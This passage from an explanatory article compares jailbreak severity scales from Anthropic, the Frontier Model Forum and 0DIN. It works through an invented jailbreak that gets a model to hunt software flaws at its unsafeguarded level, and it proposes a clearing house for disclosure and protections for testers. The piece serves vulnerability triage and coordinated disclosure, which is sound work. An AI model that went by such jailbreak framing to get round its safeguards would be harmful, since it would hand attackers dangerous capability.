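A jailbreak gets the highest capability-gain score, 4, if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, and its misuse would have severe consequences. If the capability-gain score is zero, the calculation stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise, as SecurityBrief UK explains, Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into an initial level. It can raise this level but not lower it. For example, it might raise the level if a narrow or unreliable jailbreak had already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

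Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding the scores fits this if each axis is also logarithmic, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. But a zero score on one axis doesn't make the total zero, as a zero factor would in a product. Without the special rule for capability gain, a public and easy jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still get a high total.

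The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, has published a similar scheme, version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum's six member firms are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Kumari reports that the framework is meant to help developers identify which weaknesses need attention. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

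The framework has four components, each with a score from 0 to 3.

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Adds nothing to what existing models or tools can do | Gives abilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack |
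| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to keep steering the model | Lets a novice run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The Forum adds the severity and likelihood scores to get a final rating from low to critical. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the other three factors, so a jailbreak that offers attackers nothing new can't get a high rating just because it is easy to use.

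Take an invented jailbreak that gets a model to search for unknown software flaws as well as it could without safeguards. It works on several kinds of program but not on other tasks. An experienced user has to correct the model a few times, and the tester found the jailbreak after three weeks with an ordinary account. Reasonable scores would be 3 for capability gain and 1 for each of the other components:

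severity = 3 + 1 = 4, likelihood = 1 + 1 = 2, total = 6 out of 12.

Another rater might give 2 for scope or deployment, since the intermediate scores require judgement. If the tester then posted the prompt on a forum, ease of discovery would rise to 3 and the total to 8, so how a tester discloses a jailbreak can change its rating.

If a rival company releases a model that finds the same flaws for anyone who asks, the jailbreak's capability gain falls to 0. The jailbreak still works as before and its other scores still add up to 5, but those scores no longer matter much.

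### Objections to the two scales

A baseline that moves with the available tools is sensible for deciding which report to handle first, but it is a poor way to judge a company's safeguards because one careless competitor can lower the ratings of everyone else's jailbreaks. A provider could then point to ratings of zero even though its own filters had failed every time. Tom's Hardware notes that the Forum doesn't regard a zero as harmless and expects companies to deal with such jailbreaks through their usual policies and security ratings.

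In the draft, a jailbreak can score zero on Anthropic's discoverability axis if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Someone else could still find the same technique, and a lower rating could leave it unfixed for longer. The rule might also tempt a frustrated tester to publish to raise the score. It would be better to estimate how much work an independent attacker would need to find the technique.

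Both scales cover only cyberattacks, so a tester can't use them to rank a jailbreak for nerve agents against one for malware, or to rate a finding that a model encourages suicide.

Neither scale directly counts how many companies' models a jailbreak works on. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a rival score from a bug bounty operator that does. It gives a weight of 25 per cent to the share of companies affected, 15 per cent to the share of models, 30 per cent to the share of subjects to which testers can adapt the jailbreak and 30 per cent to the average quality of the replies. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has an average quality of 80 per cent. With ten points divided according to those weights, its score is

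2.5 × 3/5 + 1.5 × 7/10 + 3 × 2/3 + 3 × 4/5 = 6.95.

If the jailbreak affected only one company and two models, the score would fall to about 5.2. None of the four terms measures whether the replies give an attacker anything new, so a jailbreak that reveals only textbook material could get the same score as a dangerous one. A clearing house could use both kinds of score, one to decide whom to warn and the other to decide how urgently.

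Who assigns the scores may matter more than the formula. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in AI Frontiers that providers have a reason to understate severity, because they like to announce that their models withstood outside testing. The Forum's members also make many of the models that its framework will rate. But an outsider may be unable to assign the scores alone, because a capability gain of 3 requires a comparison with a model that has no safeguards, and for a closed model, often only the provider can run one.

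Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that companies publish scoring rules detailed enough for an expert in the field to apply, and ideally let reporters appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval and would have to include these cases in published statistics. The company could still treat one report unfairly, but a pattern of unfair treatment would be visible. The expert would need controlled access to the model, which a company might be reluctant to give.

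### A clearing house for jailbreaks

As a longer-term measure, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearing house, an independent organisation that would receive jailbreak reports from anyone on behalf of all companies. It would check who the reporters are and grade their findings with help from outside specialists. It would then tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a deadline for fixes. Afterwards, reporters could publish with credit and collect a bounty from a fund the companies pay for.

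The model for this is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at the Software Engineering Institute, which has handled software flaws since 1988. It receives reports, works with all the affected companies and publishes advisories after they release fixes, so no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

A small part of such a system already exists in FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that researchers at six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released in July 2026. It sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. AI Frontiers describes it as early-stage and dependent on companies' willingness to engage. FLARE-AI gives people a place to send reports, but it can't decide how severe a jailbreak is or make a company respond.

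A full clearing house would probably have helped Barton-Cooper most. It could have confirmed his report had arrived, checked its severity and contacted other companies whose models had the same weakness. In the Fable 5 case, an independent rating might have helped officials choose a narrower response, but the clearing house would have had to produce it within days. It could have done less about Kimi, since nobody can withdraw the released weights and Moonshot might not have taken part.

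The Frontier Model Forum's members already have a way to share information about threats, but neither SpaceXAI nor Moonshot is on its list of members. A voluntary clearing house could have the same gap if only the companies that already answer reports joined. Governments could require companies to take part, but a law in one country might have little effect on a developer in another.

A central store of unfixed jailbreaks would also attract thieves and spies. The clearing house could limit the damage from a leak by deleting harmful replies after grading them and sending each company only the prompts that affect its models. It would have to choose carefully which government agencies to tell, since some might want to exploit a jailbreak instead of getting it fixed. The companies that funded it might also press it to give lower grades.

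People who report jailbreaks through a clearing house would still need protection, because they may be admitting a breach of the provider's terms, which the clearing house cannot waive. It could keep their names from the provider, but the provider might identify their accounts from its logs. The clearing house should therefore ask companies to promise them both a legal and a technical safe harbour.

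Gleave has an interest in the outcome, since FAR.AI already tests models for developers and governments and might do similar work for a clearing house. Still, the problem he and Barton-Cooper describe is real when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, because no single provider can coordinate all the fixes. If a jailbreak affects only one provider, and that provider is responsive, a clearing house might only delay the fix.

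Companies could make some of the changes now. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask them to accept reports all year for many kinds of harm, and to allow bounty participants to notify governments and other affected companies. They also want companies to share data about jailbreaks regularly and to publish how often they do so.

### The effect on testers

Checking a jailbreak can mean reading what it produced. Testers, a provider's safety staff and a clearing house's graders might all have to read detailed descriptions of torture, sexual abuse or suicide, sometimes for hours a day.

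The closest comparison is with content moderators, who review posts for social media companies. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by American moderators who said the work had caused post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. The settlement doesn't prove their claims or show how common such harm is among people who test chat models.

Testers of text models don't have to watch videos of real violence, as some moderators do. But they have to invent abusive requests and improve them until the model complies, whereas moderators review what other people have made. Some testers may feel responsible for the result, even though no one in it is real. The work may be especially hard for people who have experienced similar abuse.

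Automated grading can greatly reduce testers' exposure to harmful text. If an automated judge flags 3 per cent of 60,000 replies, 1,800 remain for a person to check. At two minutes each, reading them all would take 60 hours, while reading a random sample of 200 would take less than seven. For many research questions, testers can also choose milder requests. For example, they can test whether a role-play template defeats a model's refusals without asking the model to describe the abuse of a child.

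People who have to read the worst material should know beforehand what it contains and be able to decline a subject without giving a reason or losing pay. Employers can limit the hours, rotate the work and pay for confidential counselling. Image reviewers can start with small, blurred or black-and-white versions. Independent testers who work alone at home have to arrange such protections themselves, and should at least agree with someone they trust on when to stop.

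A report can expose its recipients to the same abusive replies the tester saw. The tester should summarise these replies in the main text and put any necessary excerpts in a separate file with a clear warning, so that recipients can decide whether to read them.
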